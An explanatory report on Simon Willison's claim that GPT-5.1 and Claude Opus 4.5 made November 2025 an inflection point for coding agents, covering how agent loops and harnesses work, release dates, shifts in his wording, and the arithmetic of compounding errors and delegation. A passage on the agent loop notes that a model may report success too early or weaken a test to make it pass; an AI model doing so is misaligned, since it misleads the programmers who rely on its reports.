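# Simon Willison's claim that November 2025 was an inflection point for AI coding

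## Coding agents and the models released in November 2025

A coding agent is a program that lets a large language model read a project's files, write code, run it, see the result and try again. The two best-known agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both date from the first half of 2025. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison argued on Lenny's Podcast that two models from the previous November, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had made such agents far more useful. He said that agents using these models followed their instructions almost all of the time, and that this changed software engineering.

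Willison calls November 2025 an "inflection point", meaning a moment when a small improvement in a model makes many harder tasks workable. Other programmers had a similar impression that winter, and Willison collects their accounts and his own under the tag "november-2025-inflection" on his blog.

### Who Simon Willison is

In *About me*, Willison describes himself as an independent open-source developer who writes about language models, coding agents and AI security on a blog he has kept since 2002. He co-created Django, a framework for building websites in Python. He also created Datasette, a tool for exploring and publishing data, and LLM, a program for using language models from the command line. Before going independent, he was an engineering director at Eventbrite, a ticketing company that had bought a startup he co-founded. He has spent years on the dangers of language models as well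 as their uses, and coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks that hide hostile instructions in the text a model processes.

He also discloses his interests. AI companies often invite him to try products before release, frequently under confidentiality agreements and with free use of their models. He had early access to Opus 4.5 over the weekend before its release, as he recounted in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025). He reports that the only money he has taken from these companies was from OpenAI, which paid for his time at a GPT-5 preview that it filmed for a video. He works one day a week for Prime Radiant, an applied AI research lab. He is an enthusiast with unusual access, though none of these arrangements gives a vendor control over what he writes. Much of his programming is on open-source tools he designed himself, which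 are probably easier for an agent to work on than a large company's old code.

### One bug fix, step by step

The language model at the center of an agent only takes in text and produces more text. It handles text as tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. Willison's *How coding agents work* gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which becomes six tokens when followed by a space. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of the company's agent, defines a model's context window as the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that the model can use in a single call.

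A model needs other software, called a harness, to open a file or run a program. The harness is an ordinary program that sends text to the model, finds any requests for such actions in the reply, carries them out and sends the results back as more text. Programmers call these requests, which follow an agreed format, tool calls. In *What is agentic engineering?*, Willison defines the whole arrangement this way: "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

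Anthropic illustrates the loop in its documentation for developers with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The name suggests a file that handles logins, and the tests are small programs that check whether the code in it behaves as it should. The run goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the request, along with some standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call to run the tests. The harness runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures.
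2. The model requests two files, the faulty code and the tests themselves. The harness returns their contents.
3. The model sends an edit to the code, then a call to run the tests again. This time all three pass.
4. The model replies with text only, a short message that it has fixed the bug. Since the reply contains no tool call, the loop ends and the programmer gets the message.

In this example, the first edit works. If a test had still failed, the agent would have sent the new error message to the model along with everything before it, and the model would have written a second edit, and if necessary a third. A bigger job, such as reorganizing the login code and updating its tests to match, can take dozens of tool calls. An agent applies and runs the code and returns any errors to the model automatically, whereas someone using an ordinary chatbot has to paste the code into the project,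 run it, copy the error back into the chat and ask again.

The model's own reply ends the loop, and the basic loop has no separate check that the reply is true. A harness can stop a run that exceeds a limit on steps or spending, if the programmer has set one, but it cannot detect whether the bug is gone except through whatever tests the model chooses to run. The loop ends the same way whether the model has repaired the code, reported success too early, or weakened a test to make it pass. This is one reason why the quality of the model matters so much, and why a programmer may still want to look at the result.

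The model retains nothing from one call to the next, as Willison explains in his guide, so the harness has to resend the entire conversation with each call, including all the accumulated files and test results. On a long job, this can fill the context window. The harness then replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, which can omit early instructions.

### The model and the harness

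Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the agent into models that reason and tools that act, with Claude Code as the layer around the model that supplies the tools and manages what the model receives. Opus 4.5 is a model, and Claude Code is a harness that can run it or another Claude model. OpenAI's naming is less clear. Bolin notes that "Codex" covers several products (a command-line program, a cloud service and a code editor extension) built around one harness, and OpenAI also uses the word in model names. Below, "Codex" means the harness unless a model's full name appears.

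A simple harness is not hard to write. Willison reckons that a few dozen lines of code will do for a basic loop, though a good one takes a great deal more work. Bolin's description of Codex gives an idea of where the work goes. Before the programmer's request reaches the model, Codex puts a good deal of other text in front of it:

- general instructions on how to behave, which Codex can vary from model to model
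- definitions of the tools, including one for running commands and one for updating a plan
- an account of which folders the model may change and when it has to ask permission
- any standing instructions from the programmer, and the folder in which the work is to happen

The programmer may type a single line, but the model can receive hundreds of lines of instructions before that line. The model gets all its information about the project through the harness.

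A better agent can therefore come from a better model or a better harness, and a programmer who notices an improvement may not know which one caused it. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* divides an agent slightly differently, into three layers: a language model, a reasoning model produced by further training, and a harness that gets more out of the reasoning model.

In November 2025, coding models and their harnesses changed together. According to OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), the model's training included tasks meant to make it a better collaborator in the command-line version of Codex, so OpenAI had fitted the model to the harness before release. Anthropic updated its harness on the day it released its model, so "Opus 4.5 in Claude Code" meant a new model in a changed harness. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* announced two upgrades to Claude Code: a planning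 mode that asks questions first and then writes a plan the user can edit, and a desktop version that can run several sessions side by side.

### How 2025 led up to November

Willison considers reasoning one of the year's big advances. A reasoning model generates text that works through a problem before it answers, which takes more time and tokens but often gives a better result. Reasoning is especially helpful for debugging because the model can trace an error back through the parts of a program that call one another, making tool calls to inspect each part.

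OpenAI had started the trend of reasoning models in 2024 with o1. Anthropic released its first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on February 24, 2025. Willison (2025) observed in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* that most of the big model families had one by then, including Google's Gemini and the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen. Only Mistral and Meta's Llama did not.

Reinforcement learning was the other factor. A language model first learns by predicting the next token in a vast amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it instead attempts tasks, and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed. Code suits this method unusually well because a computer can check whether a program runs and passes its tests, so no person has to judge each attempt.

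Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the progress in 2025 came from this, because the companies publish little about their training. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives more detail than most about the training material. It lists real software engineering work, such as creating pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code), reviewing code and building the visible parts of websites, and describes the underlying reasoning model as trained on agentic tasks, the kind of work an agent does with tools. It gives no details of how OpenAI scored the attempts.

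The coding harnesses came out early in the year. Anthropic introduced Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24 (Willison, 2026, *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*), and OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex in April. Claude Code was nine months old when Opus 4.5 came out. Programmers had already had the loop, the tools and the reasoning models for most of a year, so the November claim must be about how well they worked together, not about the invention of any of them. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) calls both November models incremental improvements on the ones before them, which were also recent. GPT-5 had been out for about three months and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for eight weeks.

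### The releases of November and December 2025

| Date in 2025 | Model | Maker | Where people could first use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 12 | GPT-5.1 (Instant and Thinking) | OpenAI | ChatGPT |
| November 18 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Gemini app and Google's developer tools, in preview |
| November 19 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | Codex |
| November 24 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Claude apps, Claude Code and other companies' software |
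| December 11 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | ChatGPT and other companies' software |

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), mostly describes a warmer tone and new personality settings. It also promises better instruction following, with examples from everyday chat. It mentions coding once, in a sentence about test results, and does not present the model as a turning point for programmers. The releases relevant to programmers came a day later, on November 13, when OpenAI made GPT-5.1 available for use in other companies' software and, as Willison noted on his blog that day, released Codex versions of it.

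One of these, GPT-5.1-Codex, was the default model in Codex for less than a week before GPT-5.1-Codex-Max replaced it on November 19. OpenAI recommended Codex-Max only for coding work in Codex or similar tools. Codex users who kept the default therefore spent the end of November with Codex-Max rather than the general-purpose GPT-5.1 model that OpenAI had announced on November 12. "GPT-5.1" in Willison's claim is best understood as the name of the whole family.

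Google released Gemini 3 in the same two weeks, but Willison leaves it out of his accounts of the inflection point. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) called it the company's best model yet for agentic coding, and Google launched its own coding platform, Antigravity, the same day it released the model.

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on November 24. Willison wrote that day that the model had come out in the morning, and Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, an entry in the research group's catalog of models, gives the same date. The model's technical name ends in 20251101, but November 1 was not the release date.

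The table includes GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) is dated December 11, because Willison has not always named the same models when making his claim. On January 4, 2026, he wrote of "GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 in November", misdating GPT-5.2. The mistake is understandable because many programmers, including Willison, explored the new agents during the December holidays, when GPT-5.2 was already available and worked in Codex. He had used GPT-5.2 with Codex that month to translate a program from Python into JavaScript. People may therefore credit OpenAI's November models with some of the effect of GPT-5.2.

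None of these models is still current. As of December 2026, the leaders are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra series and Google's Gemini 4 family. When Opus 4.5 was released, it ranked second among the 148 models Epoch AI was tracking. It now ranks 65th of 248.

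## What Willison said, and how his wording changed

Willison repeated the November claim for a year in blog posts, interviews and conference talks, and kept rephrasing it. Some of the differences are only stylistic, but others affect how one would test the claim, such as which OpenAI model he meant and whether he said agents got better at hard problems or at following instructions.

### From January to November 2026

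Willison did not notice a turning point immediately. On the day Opus 4.5 came out, he could not confidently tell it from its predecessor in his own work. In his review of the year, dated December 31, he called the quiet release of Claude Code in February the most impactful event of 2025. In his newsletter to sponsors covering December, he was more excited, writing that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both felt like "a next-level upgrade" for long-running agent tasks.

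Willison (2026) first made the claim on January 4, in a one-sentence blog post. It "genuinely feels to me", he wrote, as though GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 were an inflection point. He said the models had become slightly better "in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", and suddenly many "much harder coding problems open up". The post has no example or measurement, and no mention of instructions or reliability.

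Willison gave more detail within the week in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (2026). He reported that the code he wrote by hand had dropped to a single-digit percentage of his output since the two models came out, and that many expert programmers he knew had the same experience. A day later, LeadDev's *Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding* (2026) quoted him as saying that agents could now finish a job if the programmer gave them a good enough specification. He was most impressed that they could keep calling tools for hours without getting worse.

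Willison added instruction following to his claim on February 7. His *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (2026) is about a small team at a security company that lets agents write all its code, which nobody reviews. In passing, he described November as when the new models seemed to "turn the corner", with agents becoming more dependable at following instructions and handling complicated work.

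Willison gave the best-known version on Lenny's Podcast and wrote it up in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast* (2026). He said GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 were both incrementally better than earlier models, "but in a way that crossed a threshold". Before that, the code would mostly work, but the programmer had to pay very close attention to it. Now, he said, "almost all of the time it does what you told it to do". For example, a programmer could ask an agent for a Mac application and get back something better than "a buggy pile of rubbish".

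The written highlights leave out two qualifications he made aloud. In the full conversation, Lenny's Newsletter's *An AI state of the union* (2026), he said that the Mac application would still take some back and forth. He also said that programmers discovered over the holidays that the agent would follow the instructions and build the right thing "if I describe that code well enough".

The episode page on Lenny's Newsletter words Willison's claims less carefully than he did. It says the episode is about why November 2025 "changed software engineering forever", which is the show's phrase. It also says the episode covers how Willison writes 95% of his code from his phone, but he said that he had not typed about 95% of his code himself and, separately, that he writes a lot of it on his phone.

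Three more versions followed. In May he gave a short talk at PyCon US, a conference for Python programmers, and published it as *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026). He listed Gemini 3 among the models that were briefly considered the best in November 2025, but credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with making coding agents good. On September 25 he opened a talk about the year's developments with the same two models. On November 24 he marked the anniversary of Opus 4.5 with a long post about three inflection points, the earliest being November 2025.

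### How reliable the agents became

In four of these versions Willison described the agents both before and after the change.

| Version, 2026 | Before November 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| April, podcast | code mostly worked but needed close attention | did what the programmer said almost all of the time |
| May, PyCon US | "often-work" | "mostly-work" |
| September, talk | "often make mistakes" | "reliable enough to use on a day-to-day basis" |
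| November, anniversary post | needed too much correction to be a clear time-saver | "the default result was generally the right thing" |

Willison used "mostly" to describe the old agents in the April podcast and the new ones in the May talk. Taken literally, he rated the new agents in May about as he had rated the old ones in April. He probably did not change his mind in seven weeks. He was compressing six months into five minutes, and he does not use phrases like "mostly", "often" and "almost all of the time" to mean fixed rates of success. He has not published a count of how many tasks his agents got right before and after November.

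The podcast wording, a spoken remark, is the strongest of the four. Willison's later, written versions are more modest and draw distinctions that the podcast did not. In September, he attributed the improvement to the two models "when paired with their respective coding agent harnesses", where the podcast had mentioned only the models. In the anniversary post, he rated the two companies' products differently. He wrote that Opus 4.5 got most of his everyday coding problems right, while the GPT-5.1 models made Codex "reliably useful for many of my coding tasks".

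The anniversary post also comes closest to a testable claim, because it compares using the agent with working unaided. Before Opus 4.5, Willison did not use Claude Code as his main tool because he had to correct it so often that it did not clearly speed him up. With Opus 4.5, it was clearly faster than solving the problems himself. But he was looking back over twelve months of rapid change, and his impression on launch day had been less definite.

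### GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2

Willison's misdating of GPT-5.2 in January was a slip, since he had reviewed the model on its release day in December. Four days later he wrote that Opus 4.5 had come out in November and GPT-5.2 in December, and he told LeadDev the same. Yet in his February post about StrongDM he again counted GPT-5.2 as part of "the November 2025 inflection point". From the podcast onward he named GPT-5.1 instead. His tag page, *15 posts tagged “november-2025-inflection”*, also credits GPT-5.1 and its Codex version, although it still includes the January post.

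Martin Fowler, a widely read author on software design, repeated the mistake in *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026), an entry he posted on his website on May 1, a month after the podcast. He quoted the January sentence and stated as fact that OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in November 2025. The podcast's show notes also link to the January version, so a listener who hears "GPT 5.1" and follows the link will read "GPT-5.2".

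The wrong date matters because much of what Willison saw for himself at the time involved GPT-5.2. An update to Willison's *GPT-5.2* (2025) describes his Python-to-JavaScript translation. The model worked for nearly four hours without his intervention and finished the job "exactly to my specification". He told his sponsors that he decorated a Christmas tree and watched a movie in the meantime. He called the translation his "first hint" of the upgrade. His November posts about the GPT-5.1 models covered new features and benchmark scores but described no coding project of his own. The translation was a favorable trial for the model, because the library came with more than 9,000 tests that the agent could use to check its work.

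Peter Steinberger, a programmer whom LeadDev also quotes, thought the step from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 was "massive". OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.2 fits the January claim better than its announcement of GPT-5.1 does. OpenAI promised that GPT-5.2 could debug code, add features and deliver fixes from start to finish with less manual intervention.

Replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1 therefore corrects the date but weakens the link to what Willison had observed. If OpenAI's models crossed a threshold only in mid-December, the January version has the right model but the wrong month, and the podcast version has the wrong model. The claim is better supported for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 than for OpenAI's model, because Opus 4.5 came out in November and Willison names it every time.

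### Five premises

The podcast version combines several ideas that need separate evidence:

1. The November models were only a little better than the ones before them.
2. This small improvement took coding agents across a threshold, so its practical effect was large.
3. Crossing the threshold meant that agents did what programmers told them almost all of the time.
4. The new models caused the change.
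5. Software engineering changed as a result.

Some people who agree that something important happened in November would deny that the improvement was small. Willison's tag page quotes Max Woolf, a programmer who had been skeptical of coding agents and who considers Opus 4.5 and its successors an order of magnitude better than coding models from a few months earlier. In the anniversary post, Willison quotes Anthropic's report that testers could now do tasks that had been "near-impossible" for Sonnet 4.5, and adds that the report held up. A small improvement could look like this to someone whose tasks had been just too hard for earlier models. But the improvement may also have been large, in which case a threshold is less necessary to explain its effects.

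Willison calls the line "invisible" and recognizes it by its consequences. For him, correcting the agent stopped taking more time than the agent saved. That balance depends on the programmer and the job as well as the model. The StrongDM team, whom Willison visited in October 2025, placed its own turning point a year before his visit, with a revised version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the team's experience, long agent runs then began to accumulate correct work rather than errors. A programmer with an old and poorly documented codebase might have reached the same point well after November 2025, or not at all. Evidence that one group crossed the line that month therefore does not show that programmers in general did.

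Willison also changed his description of what agents could do once they crossed the line. In January it was solving harder problems, in April following instructions, and in September working dependably from day to day. An agent can build a login page exactly as requested but leave a security hole in it, or write sound code for a difficult feature but edit a file it was told to leave alone. A test of whether agents solve harder problems may therefore reveal little about whether they follow instructions. This report uses the April version because it is the most specific and the most widely quoted, but it also considers the January version where the two would lead to different conclusions.

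Willison's basic explanation has stayed the same. He says OpenAI and Anthropic spent 2025 using reinforcement learning to improve the code their models write, and that the results showed in November. He has become more willing to credit the harnesses as well, and mentioned them alongside the models in both May and September. Fowler also singles out Opus 4.5 together with Claude Code, and adds that the Christmas break gave busy people time to try them. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told LeadDev that people had also learned to use the models more effectively. All of these factors could have contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the models alone.

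The last premise, "software engineering changed", is the vaguest. It could mean that some programmers stopped typing code, that they produced more software, or that the whole profession works differently. Willison's direct evidence mostly supports the first reading and comes from himself and people he knows. In the anniversary post he wrote that software development had "transformed beyond recognition in the last year". By then he was also counting later inflection points, so this sentence cannot be evidence about the November 2025 models alone.

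### What Willison did not claim

Willison acknowledged that the code could still have bugs. On the podcast, right after describing the inflection point, he said that he could produce 10,000 lines of code in a day and that "most of it works", and he asked how programmers might get from most to all. He also mentioned "subtle hidden bugs". In January he had told LeadDev that the models still made errors, though he thought it was trivial to have a model fix its own errors.

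Willison's early excitement about one of his holiday projects did not last. Over a couple of days in December, Claude Code built him a JavaScript interpreter (a program that runs JavaScript code) entirely in Python. He told his sponsors that it had worked "beyond my wildest expectations". By May he was calling the program buggy, slow and insecure, and asking whether anyone had needed it. He had also quietly retired quite a few other projects from that period.

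In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026), Willison admitted that he no longer read every line his agents wrote, even for software that other people would use. He still considered it "grossly irresponsible" to build software for others without looking at the code at all. He trusted Claude Code with routine work, such as a small web service that runs a database query and returns the results. This made him uneasy because, he argued, each time an unwatched agent got something right, he became more likely to trust it at the wrong moment later.

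Willison has consistently said that engineers are still needed. In January he predicted that software engineering would remain an enormous career even after people stopped typing code for a living, and on the podcast he said that using agents well took all of his 25 years of experience. In February an agent built him a Mac application in about 45 minutes, in a programming language he did not know. He wrote in *I vibe coded my dream macOS presentation app* (2026) that this did not make Mac developers obsolete, because one of them could have built something far better in the same time.

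He also limited the claim to code. He said on the podcast that a programmer can run a program and generally see whether it works, whereas it is much harder to tell whether an agent has done a good job on an essay or a lawsuit. In the same January post in which he said agents now wrote nearly all his code, he predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents, meaning a serious security failure after many people had grown used to taking risks without being harmed. In September, he said that the disaster had not really happened.

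## How a small improvement can cross a threshold

In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve changes the direction in which it bends. Growth that was speeding up starts to slow down, or the reverse. An exponential curve always bends upward, so it has no inflection point, however steep it gets. An S-shaped curve has one partway up, where growth begins to slow. In this strict sense, an inflection point in AI might mean that the fastest progress was over.

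People who use the phrase about AI usually have something looser in mind:

- a jump in ability, where a new model is far better than the trend of earlier models would predict
- a faster rate of progress, where gains come more quickly from then on, though no single release stands out
- a threshold of usefulness, where ability keeps rising along a smooth curve but passes the level at which people can rely on it for a task

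Willison's "invisible line" is best understood as a threshold. Andrew O'Shei (2026), who calls himself an innovation architect, sets a higher threshold in *Real AI inflection points alter system architecture*, a short response to Willison. In his view, a real inflection point comes when a capability is dependable enough to change how engineers design their systems, for example by letting them remove safeguards they had built around an unreliable model.

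There are two possible reasons why programmers would have noticed a big difference if the November models were only slightly better than their predecessors. Errors compound over a long task, so a model that makes slightly fewer of them can be much more likely to succeed. A small gain in the success rate can also make it worthwhile to delegate a job that programmers would previously have done by hand.

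### Fifty steps without a mistake

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a mistake at any step ruins the result. If every step has the same chance *p* of going right, the chance of finishing is *p*^50. An agent that gets 98% of its steps right will finish 36% of such tasks. Raising that to 99% halves the errors, and the agent will finish 61%. At 99.5% it will finish 78%.

| Steps in the task | Success at 98% per step | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.5% per step |
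|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| 50 | 36% | 61% | 78% |
| 500 | under 0.01% | 0.7% | 8% |

The same upgrade can therefore look very different from one programmer to the next. Someone who gives the agent five-step jobs will barely notice it. With 50-step jobs, the agent will go from usually failing to usually succeeding, and with 500-step jobs it will still fail almost every time. But success rises smoothly with accuracy in the table, with no threshold, and compounding only makes the rise steeper.

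In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to show that a task can be ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps long before success falls to some level *s*. For a success rate of 50%, that gives about 34 steps at 98% per-step accuracy, 69 at 99% and 138 at 99.5%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can manage, so progress can look slow on short tests while the length of feasible tasks grows quickly.

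The formula holds only if every step has the same chance of error and the agent never recovers from a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number, and had them keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right. But by the 15th turn, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B answering without reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors.

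Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors a model had in its history, the more new ones it made. Reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models did not have this problem. A separate test measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Keeping a running total is very different from programming, but the results suggest that reasoning had already removed one cause of failure in long runs by November 2025.

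### Does the chance of failure stay constant?

There is also evidence of compounding in more realistic work. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had tested agents on 170 tasks and measured how long each task took skilled people. Based on these results, Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. Under this model, every agent has a half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

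Under this model, an agent can achieve a high success rate only on tasks much shorter than its half-life. If Willison's "almost all of the time" means 95%, an agent with a half-life of one hour would meet that standard only on tasks that take a person a little over four minutes. METR had found that the length of task agents could do was doubling every seven months. Ord calculated that, at that pace, agents would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about a year after reaching 50%, and 99% about four years after reaching 50%. Agents would therefore become reliable enough for some people years earlier than for people who need a higher success rate.

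In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that the risk of failure fell as a task went on. This would mean that small improvements raise success rates somewhat less. If a new model doubles an agent's half-life, its success rate on tasks as long as the old half-life rises from 50% to 71% with a constant failure rate, but only to 63% with the curve Hamilton found typical of AI agents. Ord also warned that two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ twentyfold for the length of task an agent can do with 99% success.

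Even the falling risk may only be a result of averaging over tasks of different difficulty. If half of all tasks carry a 50% risk of failure per hour and the other half a 5% risk, agents will complete 72.5% of the one-hour tasks and 57.6% of the two-hour tasks. If every task carried the same 27.5% risk per hour, the second figure would be 52.6%. The risk therefore seems to fall in the second hour, although it is constant within each task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's cannot rule out a constant or even a rising risk within each task.

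Zhao also had a language model do chains of 24 or 48 calculations, with the same first 24 in both. The model got those 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short chain, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model showed the same pattern on longer chains. Real steps therefore aren't independent with a fixed chance of success, because the same step can be harder in a bigger job.

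Compounding is still a fair approximation. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compares success with the number of steps for nine models, and steady compounding fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The rest had a threshold or cliff, where strong models stayed near perfect up to a critical length and then success fell sharply. Small gains can have a larger effect when there is a cliff, because moving it slightly past the length of someone's usual task would turn regular failure into regular success.

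### Agents that repair their errors

Coding agents can test their work and try again, so the assumption that every error is fatal is clearly wrong for them. Their success depends on the share of steps with mistakes they don't repair. If an agent makes a mistake on 2% of steps but repairs half of its mistakes, only 1% of steps are left with an error, and its success on the 50-step task is 61% instead of 36%. If it repairs three-quarters of them, success is 78%, even if it gets no better at writing code the first time.

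The effects of making fewer mistakes and repairing more of them also multiply. Suppose a new model makes mistakes on 1% of steps instead of 2%, and repairs three-quarters of them instead of half. Lasting errors drop from 1% of steps to 0.25%, and the success rate on the 50-step task rises from 61% to 88%.

Some evidence suggests that agents had become better at fixing their own mistakes well before November. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports, from transcripts of failed runs, that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake, while a GPT-4 model tended to repeat the action that had failed. Agents still struggled without clear feedback. Good tests are therefore part of what makes an agent seem capable, and errors that the tests miss remain in the code.

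Repair can also create a real tipping point, because a fix may break something else. Suppose each repair introduces 0.9 new errors on average, and the agent repairs those too. One original error then leads to ten in total before the process ends. At 0.5 new errors per repair, the total is only two. At 1.1, errors multiply for as long as the agent keeps working. A modest improvement from 1.1 to 0.9 therefore makes long runs tend toward working code instead of a growing number of errors. This fits the StrongDM team's impression that long runs had begun to accumulate correct work, although the team placed the change in 2024.

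### When delegating pays

Compounding can turn a small gain into a large rise in success, but why a particular level of success matters depends on how long delegating takes compared with doing the work by hand. Suppose a task takes a programmer 60 minutes by hand, while instructing an agent and closely checking its work takes 40. If the agent fails, the programmer spends another 10 minutes cleaning up and then the full hour doing the task by hand. The average time needed when delegating is the time spent instructing and checking, plus the chance of failure times 70 minutes.

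| Agent's success rate | Time to instruct and check | Average cost of delegating |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 85% | 40 minutes | 50.5 minutes |
| 85% | 15 minutes | 25.5 minutes |

A small improvement in an agent's success rate can abruptly change whether programmers delegate, even if they gain little from it. Delegating wastes a little time at 70% success and saves nearly ten minutes per task at 85%. The break-even point is just over 71%, so a programmer whose agent improved from 70% to 73% would have reason to start delegating, although it would save only about one minute per task.

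The big saving in the table comes from checking less. If the programmer trusts the agent enough to cut instructing and checking from 40 minutes to 15, the total time falls by half even if the agent doesn't improve further. This could help explain why the change felt so large to Willison, who by May no longer read every line his agents wrote. Some of the benefit therefore depends on whether that trust is justified.

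The figure of 25.5 minutes holds only if the quicker check still catches every failure. An agent that succeeds 85% of the time will fail about three of 20 tasks. The 20 tasks take 1,200 minutes by hand, 1,010 with close checking and 510 with quick checking. If the quick check misses one of the three failures, and the bug later takes ten hours to track down and fix, the total rises to 1,040 minutes, which is longer than with close checking. If the bug takes 13 hours, writing everything by hand would have been faster. Some bugs do far more harm than that, such as a security hole that exposes customers' data.

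The threshold also depends on how bad a typical failure is. Suppose the agent's failed attempts are nearly right, and the programmer can fix them in 15 minutes instead of starting over. Delegating with close checking then takes 44.5 minutes at 70% success and about 42 at 85%. Both save time, so the improvement hardly matters. A sharp threshold is more likely when the programmer can only accept the agent's work or throw it away.

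Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a more general version of this choice in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. A worker decides how much to delegate and how carefully to check the AI's work, weighing the reward for success against the effort and the loss from failure. In their model, the best choice is almost always to delegate everything or nothing, so a very small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can flip it, for example from manual work to delegation with or without checks.

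In one of their examples, an AI succeeds at 65% of tasks and a worker at 75%. Delegating without checking therefore lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points. If the worker catches half of the AI's errors and redoes those tasks, the success rate rises to 78%. The worker has to catch about 38% of the errors to match manual work. Huang and colleagues argue that some workers will rationally check less than that, because checking takes effort and the employer bears part of the loss from errors. An increase in delegation therefore doesn't prove that results have improved.

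OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on work from 44 occupations and estimated what would happen if an expert tried a model, reviewed the result and did the job by hand if it was still unsatisfactory after one or more attempts. It found that this could save time and money, although the best model's work matched or beat the human expert's in only 47.6% of comparisons. The tasks took experts seven hours on average. If reviewing an attempt takes an hour and failure means doing the whole job by hand, delegating a seven-hour task saves time at any success rate above about 14%. This threshold rises as checking takes longer relative to doing the work.

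With break-even points this far apart, people should cross their thresholds at different times as agents gradually improve. If many of them changed their minds in the same few weeks, something other than gradual improvement must have caused the timing, such as a jump in ability or many people trying the agents at once.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers had already debated whether larger language models really gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. For example, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the debate, cites results on three-digit addition in which a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable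 numbers inside it) got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that such jumps mostly come from how researchers score the models. The arithmetic is the same as in the 50-step task. If a five-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, the score is the accuracy per digit raised to the fifth power. As accuracy per digit rises from 60% to 80% to 95%, the score jumps from 8% to 33% to 77%, while the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from two to one to a quarter.

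Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on models from the GPT-3 family by scoring the same answers in two ways. Arithmetic scores jumped suddenly when they required a perfect answer, but improved smoothly when they counted wrong tokens. With more test questions, they found that small models that had seemed incapable did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

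All-or-nothing scoring may still be the right choice. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 gets only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000 and useless to someone who needs the sum. Code is often like this, since one wrong character can stop a program from running.

I find the two positions compatible.

 

A model's coding ability can improve smoothly while its usefulness rises steeply, as Willison's claim requires. The right measure depends on what the user can do with code that is almost right. Partial credit is fairer for a programmer who can fix a small mistake in a minute, but only complete success counts for a user who can't read the code.

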